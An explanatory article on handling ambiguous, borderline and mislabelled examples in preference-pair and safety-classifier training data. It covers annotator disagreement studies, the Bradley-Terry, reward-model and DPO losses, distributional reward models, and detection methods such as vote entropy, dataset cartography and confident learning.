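# Handling ambiguous and borderline examples in preference and safety-classifier training data

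## Preference pairs, safety labels and the kinds of doubtful example

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text and then go through further training, much of it based on human judgements, that shapes how they answer. To teach general quality, developers ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better. The prompt, the two responses and the recorded choice form a *preference pair*. To teach safety, developers ask people whether a prompt or response breaks a written policy, and train a *safety classifier* (also called a guard model) on the answers. Both kinds of data contain doubtful examples, which can arise because annotators disagree, the policy does not cover the case, or someone clicked the wrong button. These examples look much alike in a finished dataset but need different treatment depending on the cause.

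### Collecting a preference pair

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia took prompts that people had sent to chatbots and generated two responses to each, using two different models from a pool of 17. Three to five annotators then compared the responses independently. Each annotator either chose a point on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" or marked both responses as invalid, and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. The scale has no midpoint, so annotators could not choose a tie.

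Ties still arise when the votes are averaged and rounded. Wang and colleagues coded the votes from −3 to +3, dropped any pair that an annotator had marked invalid, and kept the three scores that agreed best. If those three spanned more than two points, they dropped the pair. Otherwise they averaged the scores and rounded the result. For example, scores of −1, +1 and +1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair enters the published dataset as a tie. The team excludes ties when training its own models, so a pair with a two-to-one vote can be left out of training.

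Other teams let annotators register doubt directly. The five-point scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has "about the same" in the middle.

### Assigning a safety label

Safety annotators apply a rule that somebody else wrote. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation and contrast it with descriptive annotation, which asks for annotators' own views. Preference collection is closer to descriptive annotation, though Wang's annotators also had guidelines, such as penalising answers in the wrong language. Detailed guidelines raise agreement considerably, but Röttger and colleagues point out that they always leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement.

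The dataset in *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. Its policy defines 12 core hazard categories, including violence, harassment and privacy, and gives inclusion and exclusion rules and examples of near misses. Twelve annotators labelled the conversations, and each conversation received at least three labels. Annotators could choose "Safe", one or more hazard categories, or "Needs Caution" if the context left the answer unclear. The instructions give "Off-course you want to hurt me!" as an example of "Needs Caution". Quality leads rechecked a portion of every batch.

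The developers then had to reduce all this to two classes. They counted every hazard category as unsafe and took a majority vote. For the experiments in the paper, they counted "Needs Caution" as safe, but noted that a stricter product could count it as unsafe. An annotator's "I can't tell" therefore became "safe" in the training data. This is a *hard label*, which records a single class as certain.

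Guidelines can also change during labelling. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and at first disagreed on 31 posts in one subset. Discussion settled 21 of them and led to clearer guidelines. A third annotator decided the other ten, and the final labels do not distinguish them from the rest.

### From labels to losses

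Training on preference pairs usually starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The score $r(x,y)$ measures how good response $y$ is, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 0.41 gives 0.6, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

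A *reward model* is a network that learns such scores from preference pairs. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the network's weights, $r_\phi$ for the scores it gives, $D$ for the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it, $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*. At a margin of 0 a pair contributes a loss of 0.69, and at a margin of 3 it contributes 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so training on a hard label always pushes the margin wider, however close the vote was. Developers then use the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of high-scoring responses and penalises drift from the starting model.

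Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of that reinforcement-learning problem: the best language model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = s_\theta(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

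where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, normally the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

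$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The margin is now the difference between the two $s_\theta$ terms. In both losses, a pair with margin $m$ affects the weights in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.05 when $m = 3$ and 0.95 when $m = -3$. Pairs therefore have the most effect when the model's ordering disagrees with the recorded preference, which is useful if the record is right. But a model that has learned the general pattern will tend to order a wrongly recorded pair correctly, and the wrong record then affects the weights at nearly full strength.

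Neither loss can represent a *tied pair*, in which neither response is clearly better, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns probability only to one response or the other winning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that developers commonly discard such pairs.

A safety classifier has a simpler task. It gives each text a probability $p$ of being harmful under the policy, and its loss on one text is the binary cross-entropy

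$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

with $y = 1$ if the recorded label is harmful and $y = 0$ if it is harmless. (The reward-model loss is the same expression with $y = 1$ and $p = \sigma(m)$.) To act on $p$, the operator picks a threshold $t$ and blocks every text with $p \ge t$. Suppose a missed harm costs four times as much as a false alarm. Blocking is then the cheaper choice whenever $4p \ge 1-p$, so the threshold should be 0.2. This holds only if the classifier has good *calibration*, meaning that one in five of the texts it scores at 0.2 really is harmful.

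A classifier's label for a text near the threshold can change for reasons that have little to do with the text's content. The Qwen3Guard technical report (Qwen, 2025) describes doubling the proportion of safe examples in an evenly mixed training set, after which some borderline test texts moved from unsafe to safe.

### Four kinds of doubtful example

An *ambiguous* example is one that careful, informed annotators would disagree about. A *borderline* example is a text close to the line a safety policy draws. A *mislabelled* example has a label that is wrong by the annotators' own standard. A *difficult* example is one that a given model learns late or not at all, whatever the reason. The cases in the table are invented.

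| Kind | Source of the doubt | Preference pair | Safety label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Readers differ | Two condolence notes to a colleague, one short and plain, the other long and warm | "You'll be sorry on Monday", without context: a threat, or a joke between friends |
| Borderline | The policy line is close | The policy bans lock-picking lessons. One response explains how a lock works and stops there; the other refuses | The policy bans building instructions for weapons. A museum text explains a crossbow trigger but gives no measurements |
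| Mislabelled | The record is wrong | Asked for 17 × 6, one response gives 102 and the other 112. The annotator clicked on 112 by accident | A polite refusal that the annotator marked harmful because the user's question was harmful |
| Difficult | The model fails to learn it | Two long programs, one with a bug that any programmer would find by running it. A small model keeps favouring the tidier-looking one | A threat in regional slang that every local annotator recognises and a small classifier misses |

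Ambiguous and mislabelled examples are the hardest to tell apart, since both show up as disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers a workable test. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations anonymously, including their own. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. One item paired the statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. It drew all three labels, but two of them counted as errors because the annotators who had given them no longer stood by their explanations. Across all 500 items, which came from a pool on which earlier annotators had already disagreed, an average of 1.5 labels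 per item survived the review, so much of the disagreement was sincere.

The test depends on having explanations and a second round, and most datasets have neither. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a test that needs neither. It counts a pair as an error if the chosen response has a lower grade than the rejected one, and as disagreement if annotators agree on the winner but grade the responses differently. This catches pairs whose grades contradict the choice, but it misses a mistake that reverses both the winner and the grades, and it has no category for honest disagreement about which response won. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) called for theoretical work on what separates an error from a hard case, and the question is still open.

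Borderline texts need not be ambiguous. If the policy is precise, every annotator may place the crossbow text on the same side of the line, even though it is a close case. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), an image moderation benchmark, similarly notes that an item can have a sound label and still be easy to misjudge when a small clause in the policy changes the answer. Companies sometimes have a separate action for content near the line. According to Meta's *Taking action*, the company often reduces the distribution of content that falls just short of its standard for removal.

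Where the policy is vague, the two kinds merge. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe chatbot responses that changed the subject when a user turned offensive. Experts had labelled these responses safe, but some annotators marked them unsafe because the chatbot never objected, and the policy had no clear rule on deflection. For this kind of disagreement, they propose clarifying the policy. They propose better training when annotators misunderstand the task, and deliberation about whose view should count when values conflict. They concede that a vague policy and a conflict of values are hard to separate, because clarifying the wording often means taking a side. Rewording a policy can help find the vague parts. The team that built *CoPE* (2025), a content-labelling model, ran the same texts through an automatic labeller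 under reworded policies and looked for labels that changed.

Difficulty has to be measured on a model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's learned step as the training step after which its margin stays above a fixed value. As a proxy that takes less compute, they train a model on half the data and compute its loss on the other half. The order of the pairs was much the same across repeated runs, but larger models could make use of harder pairs, so the cut-off for "too difficult" depends on the model. To check whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues flipped the hardest 40%, and performance did not recover. This does not rule out that some were mislabelled. If a quarter of them were, flipping them all would correct one label for every three it made wrong.

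*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses "difficult" more loosely, for pairs whose two responses received nearly equal ratings from a language model, and also calls these pairs "subtle or ambiguous". Nearly equal ratings suggest a tied pair, but they do not establish that people would disagree or that a model would be slow to learn the answer.

One example can belong to all four kinds. Suppose a response warns which two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. It is borderline under a policy that bans recipes for poisons but allows safety advice. Careful annotators may disagree about it, which makes it ambiguous. A small classifier that has learned to react to the names of gases may never label it correctly. If an annotator marked it "harmful" while meaning to judge the user's question, it is also mislabelled. That mistake in one person's vote doesn't change whether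 the text is ambiguous.

### Three treatments and the six-to-four pair

*Discarding* removes the example from the training data. *Relabelling* changes the label, which for a preference pair usually means *flipping* it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. *Softening* replaces the hard label with a *soft label*, a probability such as 0.6, and *reweighting* changes how much the example counts in the loss.

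In an invented example, a user writes, "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?" Response A gives three short steps, ending with the small claims court. Response B is longer and more sympathetic, and includes a draft letter. Ten annotators must choose between them, with no option to abstain, and six prefer A while four prefer B. A majority vote records A as the winner, just as it would if all ten had preferred A, whereas a soft label would record 0.6 for A.

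The four dissenting votes are hard to interpret. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal the overall split but nothing about its cause. Their formulas show that a 60 to 40 split in a population can arise in very different situations, three of which appear below.

| What the population is like | Chance that a person's second answer differs from the first | Share who would choose "no preference" |
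|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A and wavers | 48% | 0% |
| Six in ten firmly prefer A, four in ten firmly prefer B | 0% | 0% |
| Two in ten firmly prefer A, the rest have no preference and pick at random | 40% | 80% |

If annotators waver, the developer should average out the noise, but if they are firmly divided, the developer should use models that adapt to different users. Where most people have no preference, the developer should ask for more information or record a tie. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to ask the same people the same question twice and let them abstain. The proof assumes that people without a preference choose as if by a fair coin, and Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. Real annotators do waver, though. When the annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons, they favoured the same response only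 68% of the time.

The 0.6 is also a rough estimate because it comes from only ten votes. Even if the population were evenly divided, ten annotators would split six to four or more unevenly about three times in four.

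## How often annotators disagree, and why

Splits like six to four are common in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose makers had published only combined labels. MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, calling one response slightly or significantly better or declaring a tie. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators per pair scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between a person's two scores as a slight preference and a gap of two or more points as a significant one.

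"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" counts a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge. In some pairs, one annotator significantly preferred the first response and another significantly preferred the second. This happened in 74 of the 500 held-out test pairs from MultiPref and 69 of the 576 from HelpSteer2.

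Hiring experts doesn't eliminate disagreement. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, where two screened experts and two crowdworkers annotated each pair. The two experts gave different answers 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a separate answer. On 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners. A developer who had hired only one group would have seen a unanimous vote on those pairs. For some purposes this does little harm, since both groups' votes rank the six models in MultiPref in the same order. Jha suspects that reward models are more vulnerable because they learn from individual pairs, but did not test this.

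Early work on learning from preferences reported similar figures. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The hired labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

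Annotators disagree partly because some pairs are closer in quality than others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two comparisons from the same data, each with 22 votes. In one, both summaries are about whether a road trip should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new, and the votes split 11 to 11. In the other, all 22 voters preferred a clear summary to a disjointed one. Jha's results fit this explanation less well, because experts and crowdworkers disagreed with each other about equally often whether the two models behind a pair were close or far apart in quality. But a model's average quality may be a poor guide to how close two particular answers are.

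### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
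| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | A more or a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Rejecting physical discipline for pets, or listing "acceptable" forms of it | 16% | 0% |
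| Refusals | Capabilities | Declining a garbled sum, or attempting it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Helping with a video game about overthrowing the US government, or declining | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors in the responses | Two wrong algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

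Length is the most frequent cause of disagreement in both datasets. The refusal rows depend heavily on the prompts. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a harmlessness dataset, which probably explains why two of those rows are empty for HelpSteer2.

Three of the authors then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the coders had to name exactly the same set of causes. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is moderate agreement, and the samples are small. Even on 100 pairs, a share of 24% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The table is precise enough to show that style matters a lot, but not to rank causes that are a few points apart.

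### How much of the disagreement is error

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how the field treats varying labels, summarizes this finding as fewer than 25% of disagreements being pure annotation error. That figure matches the last row of the table, but the row counts pairs whose *responses* contain errors rather than annotation errors.

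In the number-theory pair, one response names a method for factoring numbers and the other a method for listing primes, but the user had asked for neither. Annotators who disagreed over these two wrong answers may not have made a mistake. Conversely, the coders would have put a misclick on the necklace question in the verbosity row, because they had no record of annotators' reasons and could see that one answer was seven times as long as the other. The table therefore doesn't set an upper limit on annotator error.

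The definition of a diverging pair also leaves out some of the noisiest votes, since it drops pairs on which every preference was slight. In the repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators favoured the same response again in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of the 46 where they had called it much better. These rates are rough because the test had only ten participants, but about a quarter of even the strong preferences did not hold for three days.

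In the summarization project, researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. If those comparisons resembled the rest, discussion resolved at least three quarters of the disagreements, so most of them did not come from fixed differences in taste. One reader had missed something, or the two had weighed accuracy against brevity differently until they settled on a common standard. A common standard is easier to reach in summarization because the instructions define a good summary and rank the criteria. No comparable instructions settle how long an answer about necklaces should be. People also feel some pressure to agree when they discuss a comparison, so the 95% may overstate the share of comparisons that have a right answer.

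Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced that pressure by making their second round anonymous. Their 500 items had received 878 distinct labels, 378 more than one per item. After the review, no annotator still endorsed 129 of the labels, a number equal to about a third of those 378 extras. At least one annotator retracted an earlier judgment on 37.6% of the items. Agreement, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and to 0.69 when the team instead kept only labels that the other annotators accepted. Some of that rise is automatic, since dropping labels leaves less to disagree about.

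These results support the claim that most disagreement is sincere, but more than a third of the disputed items contained a mistake. Discarding all dissenting votes as noise would lose many real opinions, but treating every vote as an opinion would keep many mistakes. It is uncertain how far these proportions apply to preference pairs, because judging whether one sentence follows from another leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two responses.

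### What reward models learn from divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when annotators disagree about which is better. To test whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version learned from majority labels, and the other from every annotator's vote as a separate example. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, on pairs held out from training.

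| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Majority called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly *more* confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. Training on every vote lowered confidence on both kinds of pair, to nearly equal levels (0.669 and 0.663). On HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower for diverging pairs, as it should be. The models gave ties smaller margins, so they had learned something about when two responses are equally good, but they had learned very little about when annotators disagree.

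An ordinary reward model has no good way to express a split, because it gives each response a single number. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores. In their main version, the score of response $A$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the gap between two responses follows

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

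The correlation $\rho$ is higher for pairs that more annotators called a tie, since people who see two responses as alike will score them alike. A score gap between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference for $A$, and a larger gap means a significant preference for $A$. The matching negative ranges indicate preferences for $B$. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of annotators giving that answer, and training brings these shares closer to the actual votes.

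Two pairs can both have an average gap of 0 but differ in how much annotators disagree. If the standard deviation of the gap is 0.5 for the first pair, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If it is 2 for the second, the model predicts 20% ties, with 23% significantly preferring $A$ and 23% significantly preferring $B$. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a margin of 0.

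The team used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model picks out diverging pairs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher "divisiveness" score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models, for which a smaller margin counted as more divisive, scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The model with means and standard deviations reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The best result on each dataset is about 0.16 above the ordinary models.

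The model with means and standard deviations predicted annotators' choices as accurately as ordinary models did. But an AUROC of 0.65 means that it ranks a pair annotators disagreed on below one they agreed on about a third of the time. A developer who used these scores to remove divided pairs would also remove many sound ones.

Language models acting as judges pick a winner about as often when annotators disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, a standard judging prompt produced a winner for 73.8% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of those they agreed on. Where annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge will therefore often get a clear label where people were divided, and those labels will lean towards compliance.

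### Disagreement about safety labels

Safety annotators disagree too, even with a policy to follow. When annotators relabelled WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they gave 27.5% of its prompts the opposite label. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement: mistakes about the task (*operational failure*), unclear rules (*policy ambiguity*) and different views of what is harmful (*value pluralism*). A ban on "offensive language", for instance, is ambiguous if it doesn't specify whether a lesson may quote such language.

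Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often misreport them. The team instead inferred each annotator's working rules from the labels. GPT-4o, a language model, listed the safety-relevant phrases in BeaverTails, another safety dataset, and the team merged these into 483 concepts (bullets and gunpowder became "ammunition"). A program then marked which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. Finally, the team fitted a small model for each annotator $k$:

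$$P_k(\text{unsafe}\mid x) = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,c_j(x)\Big), \qquad w_{kj}\ge 0$$

Here $c_j(x)$ is 1 if concept $j$ occurs in text $x$ and 0 otherwise, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that annotator $k$ appears to give it, and $b_k$ is a starting value. Since no weight is negative, a text is treated as safe until enough concepts count against it. A second version replaces the weights with rules such as "negotiation *and* drug acquisition", any one of which makes a text unsafe. To compare two annotators, the team lists the rules that only one of them has.

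In a test with a known answer, GPT-4o labelled the same texts twice, once with instructions to treat weapons as safe and once with instructions to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models differed in the expected concepts. Five language models also labelled BeaverTails and WildGuardMix without such instructions, and the models fitted to their labels correctly predicted 71% to 83% of held-out labels. The rule version caught 47% to 78% of the texts that an annotator had marked unsafe, so its rules only partly explain the annotator's labels.

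Any two of the five language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails sample, and the most evenly divided texts illustrate all three causes. In one WildGuardMix exchange, a user asks for the script of an unaired *Game of Thrones* episode and the response declines. Annotators who marked this unsafe were presumably reacting to the request, and the dataset's own "unsafe" label seems to reflect the same mistake. Oesterling and colleagues count such cases as operational failures. But by their description, annotators had to say only whether a text was safe, with no instruction about which part of the exchange to judge, so the labelling prompt may be at fault.

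Another WildGuardMix user, who claims to be writing a novel, asks how the US government protects critical infrastructure. The response declines to give specifics and then mentions surveillance cameras, access control and encryption. The policy would have to specify whether a partial answer to a request framed as fiction breaks the rules. The models also disagreed about a BeaverTails response that names common sexual positions, but here because people differ over whether such information is harmful at all.

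The team then applied the method to people, using the DICES dataset, in which 123 annotators rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. They compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some annotators had marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even though the task was to judge the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic, which the policy did not clearly allow or forbid.

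Differences between groups are harder to interpret. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education marked this unsafe, and those without one marked it safe. Single conversations are weak evidence about generations or schooling, and Oesterling and colleagues claim no causal link. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of harm judgements, also found that annotators' traits and the kind of harm in a prompt together predicted the ratings, though the interactions between them were small.

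Majority voting removes such minority views from the labels. The team suggests adding the under-represented groups' rules to those of the majority. Because the rules can only mark a text as unsafe, this would protect groups that see more harm than the majority does, but it would also cause more false alarms. It would not help groups that see less harm.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) draws a useful line. When disagreement comes from slips or unclear guidelines, the developer should fix the mistake or the task. When the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience, the developer should record the disagreement. For the causes above, this gives:

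| Treatment | Preference pairs | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the label | An annotator overlooked a false statement or clicked on the wrong response | An annotator judged the request instead of the response |
| Clarify the policy, then label again | The guidelines don't say when the model should refuse | The policy doesn't cover fictional requests or follow-up questions |
| Record the disagreement | Annotators differ over length, format or literary taste | Annotators differ over whether sexual information is harmful |

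Whether a cause of disagreement counts as annotator error or a difference in preference depends partly on what the developer wants. A developer who wants short answers can say so in the guidelines, and an annotator who rewards length is then making a mistake. If the goal is a model that suits different users, the developer should leave length open and keep each annotator's vote.

Underspecified prompts don't fit well in any row of the table. Two annotators who read a request differently may both be right, because only the user knows what was meant. The model could ask the user to clarify, or it could answer each reading. Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge scored answers covering several readings at 8.48 out of 10 on average, and requests for clarification at 6.94. Training on labels from such a judge would make models less likely to ask.

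*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a task's labels behave as though there were one shared answer or as though annotators differ consistently. The result applies to the task as a whole, but the causes of disagreement vary between pairs, and a single pair can have more than one. In the HelpSteer2 sample, diverging pairs had 1.6 causes on average. If some annotators find a response too long and others overlook a false statement in it, the developer has to correct some of the votes and keep the rest.

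## Detecting ambiguous and mislabelled examples

A developer has to find the doubtful examples among tens of thousands before deciding which votes to correct and which to keep. Some detection signals use the annotators' votes, and others use the behaviour of a trained model. None of these signals fully separates ambiguous examples from mislabelled ones.

### Counting votes

The entropy of annotators' votes needs no model, but it does need several votes per example. If a share $p_k$ of the annotators choose answer $k$, the entropy in bits is

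$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The six-to-four vote on the landlord question has an entropy of 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for an even split. The entropy is 0.47 bits for a nine-to-one vote and 0 for a unanimous one.

Many datasets have only three votes per example. With two possible answers, the entropy is then either 0 or 0.92, and one slip is enough to produce 0.92. If each annotator slips on 5% of clear texts, about 14% of clear texts will have split votes. Ambiguous texts also often get an entropy of 0, since three annotators will agree one time in four on a text that divides the population evenly. Entropy is also 0 when everyone makes the same mistake, such as judging the user's request instead of the response. On a rating scale, entropy ignores the order of the answers, so "slightly better" and "much better" for the same response count as different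 answers in the same way as votes for opposite responses.

### Watching a classifier learn

When a dataset has only one label per example, developers can look at how a model responds to that label. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, did this by following a classifier through training. After each epoch (a full pass over the data), they noted the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. Writing $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_E$ for an example's probabilities after each of $E$ epochs, they computed

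$$\bar q = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_E}{E}, \qquad v = \sqrt{\frac{(q_1-\bar q)^2 + (q_2-\bar q)^2 + \dots + (q_E-\bar q)^2}{E}}$$

They called the average, $\bar q$, "confidence" and the standard deviation, $v$, "variability". For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 give a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.22.

Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a map with three regions. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, and those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues called examples with high variability ambiguous because the model's predictions for them fluctuate during training, which is not a direct measure of whether people find them ambiguous. They found that hard-to-learn examples were often mislabelled.

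The examples from WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, show that the regions only loosely separate mislabelled examples from ambiguous ones. One hard-to-learn sentence contrasts a woman's meticulous handwriting with another's sloppy handwriting, and the task is to choose which of them was careless. The labelled answer is the neat writer, which is clearly wrong. In another hard-to-learn sentence, either of two men could plausibly be the one who has to be at work at 10. A third sentence, about who was in an exclusive relationship, is also mislabelled but fell in the ambiguous region.

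To see what each region contributes, the team trained RoBERTa-large, a language model of the time, on different thirds of WinoGrande.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on a separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most variable third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

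A developer who kept only the examples the model found easy would have thrown away the most useful ones. But WinoGrande's makers had checked its labels rigorously, so its hard examples were probably more accurately labelled than those in a typical dataset. Some easy examples are also necessary, because training failed altogether when the team used only the most variable examples and kept less than a quarter of the data. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) found a consistent pattern on another dataset, where variable examples carried less information a model could use than easy ones did, and hard-to-learn examples carried the least.

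The validation loss that Gao and colleagues used to measure difficulty is a close relative of this signal, except that it comes from a model that has not trained on the example. *Confident learning*, a method from *Confident Learning* (2019), also uses such out-of-sample predictions. A developer splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, predicts the labels of the part left out, and repeats this for every part. The method then counts the examples that carry label $i$ but look like class $j$:

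$$C_{i,j} = \big|\{x \in X_i : \hat p(j \mid x) \ge t_j\}\big|$$

Here $X_i$ is the set of examples with recorded label $i$, $\hat p(j \mid x)$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, and the threshold $t_j$ is the average of that probability over the examples labelled $j$. An example that passes the threshold for more than one class counts towards the most probable of them.

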